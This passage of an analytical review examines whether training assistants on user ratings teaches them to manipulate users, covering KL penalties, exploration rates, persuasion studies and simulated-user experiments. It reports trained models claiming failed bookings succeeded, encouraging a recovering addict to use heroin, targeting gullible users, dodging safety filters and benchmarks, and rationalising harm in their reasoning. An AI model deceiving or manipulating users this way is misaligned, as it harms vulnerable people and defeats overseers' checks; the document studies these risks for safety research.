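Even without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning tends to keep a model near its starting point, because it trains on the model's own replies and so mostly adjusts what the model already does. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) in which many policies solved a new task, and reinforcement learning arrived at ones close to the original model. Like the penalty, this tendency favours small shifts in existing behaviour over new strategies for influencing users.

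A penalty can also be weaker than its coefficient suggests. *ARMOR* (2026) points out that the penalty discourages replies that the starting model would rarely give, but does little to stop a policy from narrowing its behaviour to a shortcut that the starting model already used. The way the penalty is applied also matters. In *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), a method that added an approximate penalty directly to the training loss gave biased updates, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way did worse on maths than when trained with unbiased methods. *DeepSeek-V3.2* includes a correction for the same problem.

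Long training runs often replace the reference model. *ARMOR* measures divergence from the best model so far, and Lambert notes that the reference can be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. After each replacement, the penalty no longer counts the changes made up to that point. In the first worked example, one full round of training multiplies the odds of soothing by 1.5. If each round starts from the last round's policy and the advantage stays at 0.02, seventeen rounds multiply the odds by $e^{6.8}$. Soothing then reaches 90%, as it would after a single round with an advantage of 0.34. A developer who retrains each release on fresh feedback and measures divergence only from the previous release could therefore miss the large total change, because each comparison would show only a small one.

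### Early stopping and competing rewards

The length of the run also limits how far the policy moves. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) treats extra training steps and a weaker penalty as two forms of the same pressure. Under natural gradient, an idealized form of training, a run without a penalty that stops after time $t$ gives the same policy as a penalized run with $\beta=1/t$. A rare tactic grows more slowly under the ordinary updates that Rad and colleagues model, so stopping early holds it back even more.

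However, a real training run can move the policy further than the formula for $\pi^*$ predicts. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) points out that a policy trained for too long can overshoot the ideal solution, and attributes a late drop in its own model's performance to this. Choosing when to stop also requires a measure that gets worse when training has gone too far. Gao and colleagues had the gold score for this, but a developer who watches user ratings won't see them drop if influence raises them.

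Competing rewards can do something that neither a penalty nor an early stop can, which is to reverse the direction of the change. When several rewards are added together, the advantage that matters is the weighted sum

$$\Delta=\sum_i w_i\,\Delta_i.$$

The most aggressive run of Meta's trial gave user feedback and helpfulness weights of 0.3 and 0.7. With those weights, an advantage of 0.02 in user feedback adds 0.006 to a soothing reply's total advantage. If the helpfulness model scores soothing and candid replies equally, soothing replies still increase from 1% to 1.1% at $\beta=0.05$. But if it scores soothing replies just 0.01 lower, their total advantage is −0.001, and training makes them slightly rarer.

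This protects users only when another reward penalises what is wrong with the tactic. In *GLM-5*, the general stage rewards correctness, which would lower the score of a false reassurance, but it also rewards "emotional intelligence", including empathy, which could raise the score if the reassurance is soothing.

Shapira and colleagues propose a more targeted correction. It lowers the reward of any reply that agrees with a false belief by just enough to keep agreement at its starting level. When all agreeing replies have the same advantage $\Delta$ over the others, the amount to subtract is $\Delta$. They prove that the resulting policy is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced among all policies that don't increase agreement, but they did not train a model with the correction.

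The correction needs a reliable detector of agreement. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and a policy trained against a detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Influence would be even harder to detect, because a developer can't tell from the reply alone whether the user changed.

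## Whether the model is able to find ways of influencing users

The KL formulas multiply the share of replies that already use a tactic, so the result is zero if the starting model never uses it. This was the sceptic's fourth claim. Whether it holds depends on how often a model produces influential replies by chance, and on how well it can persuade people, work out what they respond to and carry out a plan over a conversation.

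### How often a tactic has to appear

Suppose a model uses a tactic in a share $p$ of its replies. The chance that the tactic appears at least once in $N$ independent replies is

$$1-(1-p)^N,$$

and the first appearance takes $1/p$ replies on average. Qiao, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Imitation to Reward Discovery*, apply these formulas to AI agents that earn a reward only when they finish a whole task. A soothing tactic with a share of 1% first appears after about a hundred replies. The five-step plan for winning a user's trust first appears after about 100,000 conversations, because the chances of its steps multiply. If users rate 1% of conversations and there is no reward model to score the rest, the first rated example takes a hundred times longer in both cases.

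When a training algorithm scores each reply against the average for its group, the model learns nothing from a group in which every reply fails. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026), a model had to find a three-colour passcode. With a code that it already got right 60% of the time, eight updates raised its success rate to 100%. With another code, all 256 attempts in a group failed, and the model never improved.

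A single success is also rarely enough for a model to learn a behavior. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small models on puzzle games in which a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. They controlled how often these games showed a player switching to the hammer in time, then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for solving puzzles. A run had an even chance of learning to switch if it was expected to produce about 35 groups of attempts that included a win with the hammer. When switching was too rare, reinforcement learning made it rarer, because the key kept earning rewards.

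If the same threshold applied to conversations, in groups of eight, the soothing tactic would require about 3,600 replies and the five-step plan about 3.5 million conversations. The threshold is specific to that puzzle, and noisy user ratings would require far more data, so the roughly thousandfold gap between the two tactics is more informative than either number.

These results both support and weaken the sceptic's claim. With four to eight times as much training, the model learned a switch in 15 of 20 runs that it hadn't learned in any run before, so a tactic that is too rare for one developer's model to learn can still be learned by a model that another developer trains for longer. When the model learned the switch, it usually learned it for all nine kinds of obstacle, including one on which it had never tried it. An assistant might likewise learn to soothe people in conversations about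 break-ups and then do it to the café owner. But *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) found that learning from a newly discovered success improved the model only on that problem, so a tactic won't necessarily spread in this way.

A model can learn a tactic it rarely uses if it is rewarded for partial progress. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. A model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time learned it, while one that started at about 0.5% never did. However, they report that models can learn even behaviour with a negligible starting probability if the reward measures how close each attempt comes. A thumbs-up doesn't measure partial progress towards influencing a user, but a turn-by-turn score like the one MICA used for distressed users would.

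### Persuading people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest study of how well models change minds. Its three experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on one issue from 0 to 100, talked with one model instructed to argue for that position, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

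The table shows how much each change to the model or its instructions added to the shift in attitudes.

| Change | Added shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| A reward model choosing each reply, open models | 2.32 |
| The same, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, open models | 0.26 (not significant) |
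| Instructions to use facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Information about the person | 0.43 |

The reward model matters most here because it learned from measured influence on real people. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's attitude would move. At each turn, it picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from 12 or 20 candidates. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, which matched the older GPT-4o. By the formula for best-of-$N$, choosing among 12 replies shifts the model's distribution of replies by a KL divergence of at most about 1.6 nats per reply, so the models already produced the more persuasive replies fairly often. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the gain was smaller for commercial models because their replies vary less,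 which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

Learning to influence users from their ratings would be much harder. Every conversation in the study included a measurement of the change that the reward model had to predict, whereas a thumbs-up is rare and mostly reflects other things. Every model was also instructed to persuade, so none had to discover persuasion through exploration. The chosen replies came from models whose weights did not change, so the experiment shows that a reward model can learn what influences people, but not that reinforcement learning would teach an assistant to influence them.

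Making the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. An AI fact-checker rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to use facts and evidence and 78% under other instructions. Using the reward model to choose replies lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, although nothing in the reward model's training rewarded falsehood. The false claims seem to have been a by-product, since telling one model to fabricate information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. The number of checkable claims, whether true or false, predicted persuasion.

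More recent models are more persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested systems including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 against human persuaders. In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved attitudes by an average of 13.9 points, compared with 8.3 for elite competitive debaters. When the AI had to write at human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it lost its advantage over debaters who had practised against it.

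Most of the effect faded, dropping from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. This is far from the permanent change in the theorem for long horizons, but users who rated a conversation as it ended would do so while the effect was at full strength.

A thumbs-up is an action, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour in an experiment where models urged people to sign real petitions. In a test by Hackenburg and colleagues with real money, Claude Opus 4.6 raised charity donations from a £1 bonus by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

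Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro for manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies on public policy, investments and health supplements, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the policy conversations, the model used at least one manipulative technique, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, in 30.3% of replies when instructed to use them. The figure was 8.8% when the model was given only a hidden goal and told not to deceive.

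Ordinary assistants have no hidden goal, so their rate is presumably lower. But even 1% would be plenty for training to find.

A model that finds a manipulative technique does not necessarily influence people more by using it. On public policy, the model instructed to manipulate used such techniques more than three times as often as the model given only a goal, but was no more effective. On health, the model given only a goal was less likely than a set of information cards to strengthen people's existing preference. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that models' rankings on one manipulation task did not carry over to others. A model's success in political argument is therefore weak evidence about how well it can calm someone worried about a business.

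### Working out what a user responds to

A model that can tell users apart can learn from fewer ratings. Suppose soothing raises the chance of a thumbs-up by 10 percentage points for one in five worried users and has no effect on the rest. The average increase is 2 points, which takes about 3,100 rated examples to detect. If the model can recognize the responsive fifth, it needs only about 125 examples from them, or about 630 rated examples overall. It can then soothe only those users.

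Many assistants store notes about a user and add them to later conversations. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tested how such notes affect a model's answers. The researchers sent 3,298 messages from invented users to 14 models and counted how often the models agreed when they should have corrected or challenged the user. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised this rate by 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose for every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect on the rate.

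The researchers gave these models the user's profile, so the models didn't have to infer it. In a harder version, the models saw only a long earlier conversation, and inappropriate agreement rose by about 2 points. It also rose when the conversation came from a different invented user, so some of the effect comes from personal conversation in general rather than from anything the model inferred about this user.

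Models seem to respond to cues in the message itself. Without any profile, they agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of those whose writers seemed open to it. The automatic grader also took openness into account, which may explain part of the gap.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), stored profiles increased agreement in some models but not in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because that model was poor at building a profile from earlier conversations. A more capable model would presumably have less trouble doing this.

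All of this is tailoring, and the political experiments are a better guide to influence. In those experiments, information about the person added less than half a point. So far, knowing what users believe has helped much less with changing their minds than with agreeing with them, which it makes easy.

### Carrying a plan across turns

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) presents a game designed to separate planning from ordinary persuasiveness. A persuader has to get a target to choose a particular policy proposal out of three by revealing some facts and withholding others. Which facts work depends on what the target already knows and values. In one version the persuader is shown this information, and in the other the persuader has to ask the target for it.

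When the target was a program that responded only to relevant facts, OpenAI's o3 won 65% of games in which it could see the target's knowledge and values, and 6% when it had to ask. Guessing would win about 10%. Human persuaders won 22% when they could see this information and 29% when they had to ask. The model asked fewer questions than people did when the information was hidden, and revealed about twice as many facts.

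When people played the target, however, o3 won 51% of the games with hidden information, and human persuaders won 34%. There were only about 40 games of each kind, but the difference from the games against the program is large. People may volunteer what they want or give way to a confident argument, so a model can influence them without the kind of planning the game was designed to test. This version of o3 dates from April 2025, so newer models may plan better.

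Better planning would change the arithmetic of exploration. The estimate of one conversation in 100,000 for the five-step plan assumes that the model takes each step independently. Suppose instead that it starts the plan in 1% of conversations and, having started, takes each of the four remaining steps with a probability of 90%. It then completes the plan in

$$0.01\times0.9^4\approx0.66\%$$

of conversations, or about one in 150. For a model that plans, a long tactic is hardly rarer than a short one. It still needs a reason to start the plan, and the later reward still has to reach the earlier steps.

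### What greater ability changes

Simple tactics don't require a frontier model, since models with 8 to 27 billion parameters have learned to manipulate simulated users. Ability matters more for tactics that require planning, and for how much a tactic raises ratings, which largely determines how much data is needed to learn it. In their paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues list low capacity, limited data and insufficient training among the reasons a system may not pursue an incentive.

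But a more capable model can also earn more good ratings honestly. It could show the café owner how to estimate passing trade and find her a better street, and she would probably press thumbs-up. The more satisfied users are with good answers, the less the model can gain by influencing them. This effect is weakest for users who want something no honest answer can give them, such as confirmation that a bad location is good.

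A model's ability to influence users doesn't always match its behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive model in the comparison with human experts, where it was instructed to persuade, yet its agreement rose the least of any model's when Meta's researchers gave it a user's profile. Its developer's training may have made inappropriate agreement rare, and according to the covariance result, reinforcement learning has little to amplify when a habit is rare. The puzzle experiments suggest that rewarding the model's usual behaviour could make the habit rarer still. But neither the expert comparison nor Meta's study trained the model on user ratings, so its behaviour in these tests may not last through a long training run in which agreement or influence earns more reward.

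## Experiments that train models on simulated users

Several research teams have used language models to play the users, because training an assistant on real people's ratings would expose those people to any influence it learned. Williams and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment of this kind. Their models learned to manipulate simulated users within a few rounds of training, but the set-up made this much easier than it would be with real users' ratings.

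### Four kinds of conversation

The policy started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. In each round it held thousands of conversations, and another language model rated its replies on a 1-to-10 scale from the user's point of view. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The policy trained on these labels before the next round.

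A copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct usually played the users and supplied their ratings. GPT-4o-mini replaced it for advice on risky actions, where Llama's simulated users weren't realistic enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 128,000 opening situations, and no training run used the same one twice.

| Environment | Situation | What earns a high rating | Assistant replies | Opening situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
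| Therapy talk | A user is tempted by gambling, drugs, theft or the like | Encouragement to give in, if the user is gameable | 1 | 76,800 |
| Booking | The assistant tries to book a flight, hotel, table or event, and the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | 2 | 12,800 |
| Advice on actions | An undecided user asks whether to do something risky | The user's good mood after doing it | 2 | 25,600 |
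| Politics | A user asks a loaded political question | Agreement with the user's ideology | 1 | 12,800 |

In a therapy conversation, the trained model told a chef recovering from heroin addiction that taking a small hit before a food critic's visit was a great idea. In a political conversation, it agreed with a user that violence is necessary for change and held up Stalin as an example. Both replies are sycophantic, but neither could change what the simulated user wanted, because a written instruction had fixed that in advance.

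The behavior in the other two environments is closer to user influence. When a booking failed, the trained model often claimed that it had succeeded, which gave the user a false belief and earned a good rating. At other times the model cast doubt on the trip or continued as if the booking had not failed.

Advice on actions is the clearest case. One simulated user, an organ transplant recipient, wondered whether to skip a dose of the medicine that prevents rejection. The trained model encouraged the user to trust their gut. GPT-4o-mini then estimated from the conversation how likely the user was to skip the dose, and the simulation used that probability to randomly choose the user's decision. Users who took the risk reported that it had felt wonderful, which could raise their rating of the assistant's next reply.

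A conversation's score was the average over its replies, and both replies got the same thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The first reply therefore got credit for helping to put the user in a good mood one turn later. Training would have to assign credit this way to reward an assistant for soothing the café owner.

In all four environments the harmful behaviour became more extreme as training went on. It also spread to situations outside the training. For example, the model trained to give advice on actions consistently lied about bookings.

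The result appeared with other models and another training algorithm. Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters also became significantly more harmful, although Williams and colleagues spent less effort tuning the training for these models. A simpler method, which trained models to imitate the best conversations and left out the worst, gave similar results, but the models learned more slowly and less reliably.

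### Learning whom to target

Most people would disapprove of a therapist recommending heroin, so in a second set of therapy runs only some of the users were gameable. The assistant saw notes about each user, as it might if it stored memories of earlier conversations. The notes suggested that gameable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the other users made their own decisions.

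When 2% of the simulated users were gameable, the assistant learned to behave harmfully towards them and behaved much as before towards everyone else. Williams and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of a user called Mateo, who had shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife. The assistant praised the independent Mateo for admitting the problem and offered to explore its causes. It told the gullible Mateo that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

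The amount of harm to gameable users hardly depended on what share of users they made up. In a post about the study, Williams and colleagues suggest that the number of examples matters more than their share, since a model can learn about Paris even if less than 5% of its training data is about Paris. This agrees with the earlier arithmetic for rare tactics.

Further runs, with half of the users gameable, changed the clues:

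- **Favourite colour.** Gameable users' notes mentioned red objects and other users' notes mentioned blue ones. The policy learned to target the first group, and faster than when the notes described them as gullible. That word may have made the starting model more careful, so that it tried harmful replies less often.
- **Subtle differences in the first message.** Without any notes, the policy struggled to tell the two kinds of user apart in one turn but had no trouble in two.
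- **Identical openings.** The policy could learn a user's type only from how the user answered. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users. The highest rate that the automatic judge could have recorded without seeing the notes was about 85%.

The last result is less alarming for a population in which gameable users are rare. Suppose 2% of users were gameable and the policy could tell users apart only as well as it did in that run. Of every 1,000 users, it would pick out 15 of the 20 gameable ones and 196 of the other 980. Only about 7% of the users it picked out would be gameable, and the rest would rate the harmful reply lower. Training would therefore discourage that reply unless it gained far more from each gameable user than it lost from each of the others. Williams and colleagues also note that when the policy can't be sure of a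 user's type, the reward for harmful behaviour depends on how common gameable users are. The 2% result therefore applies to assistants that have good clues about their users, such as stored memories or long conversations.

### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried to train such behaviour away by mixing two public collections of safety data into every round, which might have kept the policy from trying the worst replies. Harm fell slightly in some environments, but the method wasn't very effective even when safety data made up 75% of the training data.

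The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried guiding it with a general instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point scale for harm. In some runs, they used the rejected replies as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked well in every environment.

In therapy talk and politics, the filter recognized most of the harmful conversations, but the policy still learned the behaviour. Mildly encouraging replies passed the filter and got better ratings than discouraging ones. Training pushed the policy further in the same direction, until it produced replies much worse than any it had trained on. By the end of the therapy runs, the filter was rejecting almost everything. Williams and colleagues conclude that removing every harmful example may not be enough if, among the rest, slightly worse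 replies consistently get better ratings.

The filter failed differently on bookings. It stopped the policy from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, so the policy learned to talk users out of booking instead. One user wanted a pass for a film festival but worried about reading subtitles. The filtered policy agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a short film or a trailer first, without mentioning that the booking system had failed. The filter let such replies through even though its input included the error message and its instructions listed hiding an error from the user as an example of deception. Carroll (2024), in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, calls this a dangerous game of whack-a-mole, because the ratings still reward manipulation after the developer has blocked one form of it.

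The filter removed the cruder tactic of lying about a booking, which leaves the user's preferences unchanged. The remaining tactic, talk of tiring subtitles, is more relevant to the question of influence because it may change what the user wants.

### Benchmarks that missed the change

Developers usually check a new model with standard tests. The table shows the trained models' scores on three of them, where higher is worse. The first measures how much a user's stated opinion changes the accuracy of the model's answers. The second measures how much the model's feedback on a piece of writing depends on whether the user likes it or wrote it. The third measures the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a sentence is toxic.

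| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice on actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

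The tests detected some of the change in the two most openly sycophantic models. They detected none in the model that lied about bookings, and the model that talked users into risky actions scored better than before training. The therapy model trained with safety data also scored better than before, although it was still harmful in therapy conversations. A developer relying on these scores would have judged the safety training a success.

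The model trained with 2% gameable users passed because the test questions contain no notes about a gullible user. Williams and colleagues guessed that adding such notes would raise the scores a lot.

A developer might also look at the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The researchers instructed a model trained with 10% gameable users to explain its motives at length before replying. The reasoning almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user. In one extreme test, the notes described a user who had never taken methamphetamine and added that thousands of doctors were certain it would kill him. Only one of 20 replies advised him not to take it. Training had never rewarded or penalized written reasoning, yet the reasoning changed to fit the behaviour that earned high ratings.

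### How much the set-up helped

The experiment is evidence against the claim that a safety-trained model won't come across harmful tactics by random sampling. It provides much less evidence about whether ratings are too rare and noisy for a model to learn those tactics.

The researchers scored every conversation, then gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down only to the most extreme eighth (a reward density of 12.5%). Real users decide for themselves when to press a button, so a developer can't count on them to mark the most informative conversations. The scores also had little noise, because the researchers averaged the numbers from 1 to 10, weighted by the probability the rating model gave each one, instead of sampling a single rating.

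The effect on ratings was probably also far larger than in the worked example that required 31 million conversations. If a harmful reply raised the share of positive ratings from 50% to nearly 100%, the same formula gives a requirement of about eight rated examples instead of 3,100.

The instructions to the simulated users explain why the effect was so large. In therapy conversations, a gameable user wanted the chatbot to affirm a bad decision, and in booking conversations, the user disliked errors. When the chatbot gave advice on actions, the harmful choice always turned out well. The booking tool failed every time, so the chatbot never had the option of making a successful booking instead of lying.

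The starting conditions also contributed to these results. In therapy talk, the untrained model's replies already averaged roughly 2 on the five-point harm scale, so training had some harmful encouragement to amplify. In the booking task, the assistant was told that users couldn't see error messages and would learn of an error only if the assistant mentioned it. It was also told not to invent ticket details, but the trained policy invented them anyway.

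The result on long conversations also supports the sceptic's view. In exploratory runs with horizons of up to ten turns, training was unstable, and harm did not increase significantly compared with horizons of one or two turns. These experiments are therefore evidence for tactics that fit into one or two replies, but not for the five-step plan to win a user's trust.

### The researchers' replies

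Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the simulation are unrealistic, including the broken booking tool and the risky actions that always end well. They wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, and did not try to estimate how often it does. Their main defence is the 2% result. If a policy can learn to single out a small minority, the simulated feedback only needs to resemble that of a few real users. They consider this likely, because some people want validation, some rate the assistant before the harm is apparent, and nobody can check everything an assistant does out of sight.

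This is a good answer to the objection that the users were too easy to exploit, at least when the assistant can recognize the few who are. It doesn't address the objection about rare and noisy ratings, because the rating model scored every conversation with the gameable users, even though they were only 2% of the total.

They blame their training method for the null result on long horizons, and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods improve. This is plausible, because Zhang and colleagues have since trained models to comfort simulated users over about thirty turns. But nobody has tested the prediction for influence that isn't rewarded directly, and until someone does, the null result should carry some weight.

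They also defend the lack of real users, arguing that repeatedly deploying a policy and collecting fresh ratings would be costly, and that doing so with vulnerable people could be unethical. They point instead to a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead human evaluators about whether answers were correct. They argue that users should be easier to exploit than evaluators, because an assistant usually knows nothing about the particular evaluator judging it. Wen and colleagues' result makes it more credible that people can be fooled in this way, but evaluators who judge every answer they see provide reward far more often than users, who rarely press a feedback button.

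### Competing for simulated customers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who read two versions of each message, commented on them and chose one. The models learned to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

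The trained models beat the untrained ones in most comparisons, usually by a small margin. With text feedback, Llama's sales pitches won 55.9% of the time against the untrained model's, and Qwen's social media posts won 57.5%.

GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem before and after training with text feedback. The last two columns show the average relative change across both models and both methods for the original audience and for a second audience, whose members the researchers described only by age, sex, education, income and location.

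| Problem | Qwen | Llama | Change, first audience | Change, second audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 → 1.27 | 2.28 → 2.60 | +29% | +18% |
| Populism in elections | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 | +10% | +19% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 → 7.23 | 5.08 → 6.41 | +25% | 0% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60 → 1.86 | 0.98 → 1.37 | +22% | −6% |
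| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 → 4.79 | 7.78 → 5.53 | +71% | +9% |

The large relative changes come from small counts. The researchers tested each model on 1,024 products, and Llama's 14% relative rise in misrepresentation amounts to three or four more pitches. Qwen's false social media posts rose from about 17 to 49, which is unlikely to be due to chance, but Llama's became less common. The second audience preferred the trained models at least as strongly as the first did, yet several of the harms did not increase. El and Zou conclude that the findings on populism and misrepresentation are robust and that the others depend on how one describes the audience.

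The counts also suggest that the harmful content contributed little to persuasion. The share of Llama's pitches that contained misrepresentation rose by 0.3 percentage points. Even if each additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, this would explain only 0.3 of the 5.9 points by which the trained model's win rate exceeded 50%. Most of its advantage must have come from something else, perhaps livelier writing. Training can evidently teach a harmful habit that adds little to the reward. Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar by-product when they made models more persuasive.

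One test supports the use of simulated users. Real people compared short product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training, and they preferred the ones written after training in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), very close to the simulated result. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize invented claims, which could weaken the effect in practice. They did not measure whether a message changed a reader's beliefs, so their results concern persuasive writing more than influence over users in a conversation.

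### The experiment that is missing

Neither study systematically varies reward density, noise and horizon while keeping the users the same, and no other experiment with simulated users appears to have done so. The closest test varied the share of gameable users in therapy talk. Reducing that share to 2% gave the model fewer chances to learn from such users, but the ratings were as free of noise and the conversations as short as before.

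Advice on actions would be a good environment for the missing experiment, because there the assistant influences the user before the user gives the higher rating. Researchers could reveal only a random 10%, 1% or 0.1% of the ratings and add enough noise that risky advice raises the share of thumbs-up only from 80% to 90%. By the earlier formula, detecting that increase takes about 125 rated examples. If the policy starts by giving risky advice in 1% of conversations, researchers would need about 125,000 conversations with 10% of ratings revealed, roughly the number of opening situations that Williams and colleagues prepared. With 0.1% revealed, they would need 12.5 million. Repeating the runs with a reward model would show how much of this difficulty it removes. Using horizons of one, two, five and ten turns would test whether the null result for long conversations came from the training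 method.

Such an experiment would also need a group trained on random ratings. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards in training on tasks that a program can check, reports that random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a maths benchmark by 21.4 points in one case, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and researchers still disagree about the cause. A change after training is therefore weak evidence that the model learned it from the reward. The red and blue notes address this problem in therapy talk, because random drift is unlikely to have made the policy harmful only to users who like red. El and Zou's comparison of trained and untrained models is more vulnerable to this problem.

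Another useful control would be simulated users who were not written to be exploitable. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a setting in which simulated users praise a feature that the answer really has, such as its clarity, and accept refusals without objection. If a policy trained on such users' ratings also became manipulative, the way Williams and colleagues wrote their gameable users could not fully explain the manipulation.

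## What happened when assistants were trained on real users' reactions

Companies that train on real users have to rely on whatever people do, such as pressing a heart, typing another message or deleting the code they were given, whereas researchers who simulate users can collect a rating for every reply. Four companies have described their training in some detail.

| Product | Reaction used | Share of replies with a reaction | How it affected the assistant |
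|---|---|---|---|
| Chai's companion chatbots (2023) | Whether the user keeps writing or asks for a different reply | Every reply | A reward model chooses among several replies |
| Meta AI (2025) | Hearts | About 0.1% | A reward model supplies part of the reward in training |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o (2025) | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Not published | An additional reward in training |
| Cursor's coding assistant, Composer (2026) | How users respond to its work | Not published | Reward in training, with a new version as often as every five hours |

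### Chai: replies that keep people talking

Chai runs an app where people chat with AI characters that play friends, mentors or fictional figures. Users rarely rate replies, so Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, relied on behaviour that every conversation contains. They labelled a reply as good if the user kept sending messages, or if the user didn't press the button for a different reply. They then trained a small reward model to predict these labels. The chatbot wrote four replies to each message, and the app showed the one the reward model scored highest.

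The chatbot's weights never changed, and choosing the best of four replies can make any kind of reply at most four times as common. The effect on users was still large. The table shows the results of a thirty-day test on new users, relative to using no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
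| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label that lengthened conversations the most did the least to bring people back, so people don't necessarily value the replies that keep them typing. The gain in conversation length also grew with more training data, by about 11 percentage points for each tenfold increase between 62,000 and 24 million labelled replies, with no sign of levelling off.

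Irvine and colleagues did not analyse what the winning replies had in common, but Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) did so for a similar label in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*. They used 3.1 million messages that Meta's older chatbot BlenderBot had sent to real users. They had the chatbot write 20 replies at a time and chose the one a user was most likely to answer. The share of controversial replies rose from 17% to 24.5%, and of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%. Human judges liked the chosen replies no better than the chatbot's usual ones. Pang and colleagues suspect that the chosen replies provoke people into answering.

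When the researchers instead chose the reply most likely to get a joyful answer, only 8.5% of the replies were controversial, and judges preferred them. All the percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 replies per label. With so few replies, the rise in controversy could just about be chance, but the fall probably isn't. The researchers didn't show the new replies to users, so the experiment can't confirm that provocation works.

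Both teams had trouble looking further ahead. At Chai, requiring two further messages from the user worked better than requiring one, but requiring four or eight gave no additional benefit. Pang and colleagues couldn't train a useful model to predict how many more messages a user would send. These results support the sceptic's view of long plans, because even with millions of conversations, a single reply provided little information about how the rest of the conversation would go.

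### Meta: hearts and goodbyes

Meta's experiment with hearts is the best test of whether models can learn from rare reactions. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. They randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
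|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million messages (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Increase in hearts (95% confidence interval) | – | 9.7% (0.7% to 19%) | 28% (19% to 37%) |
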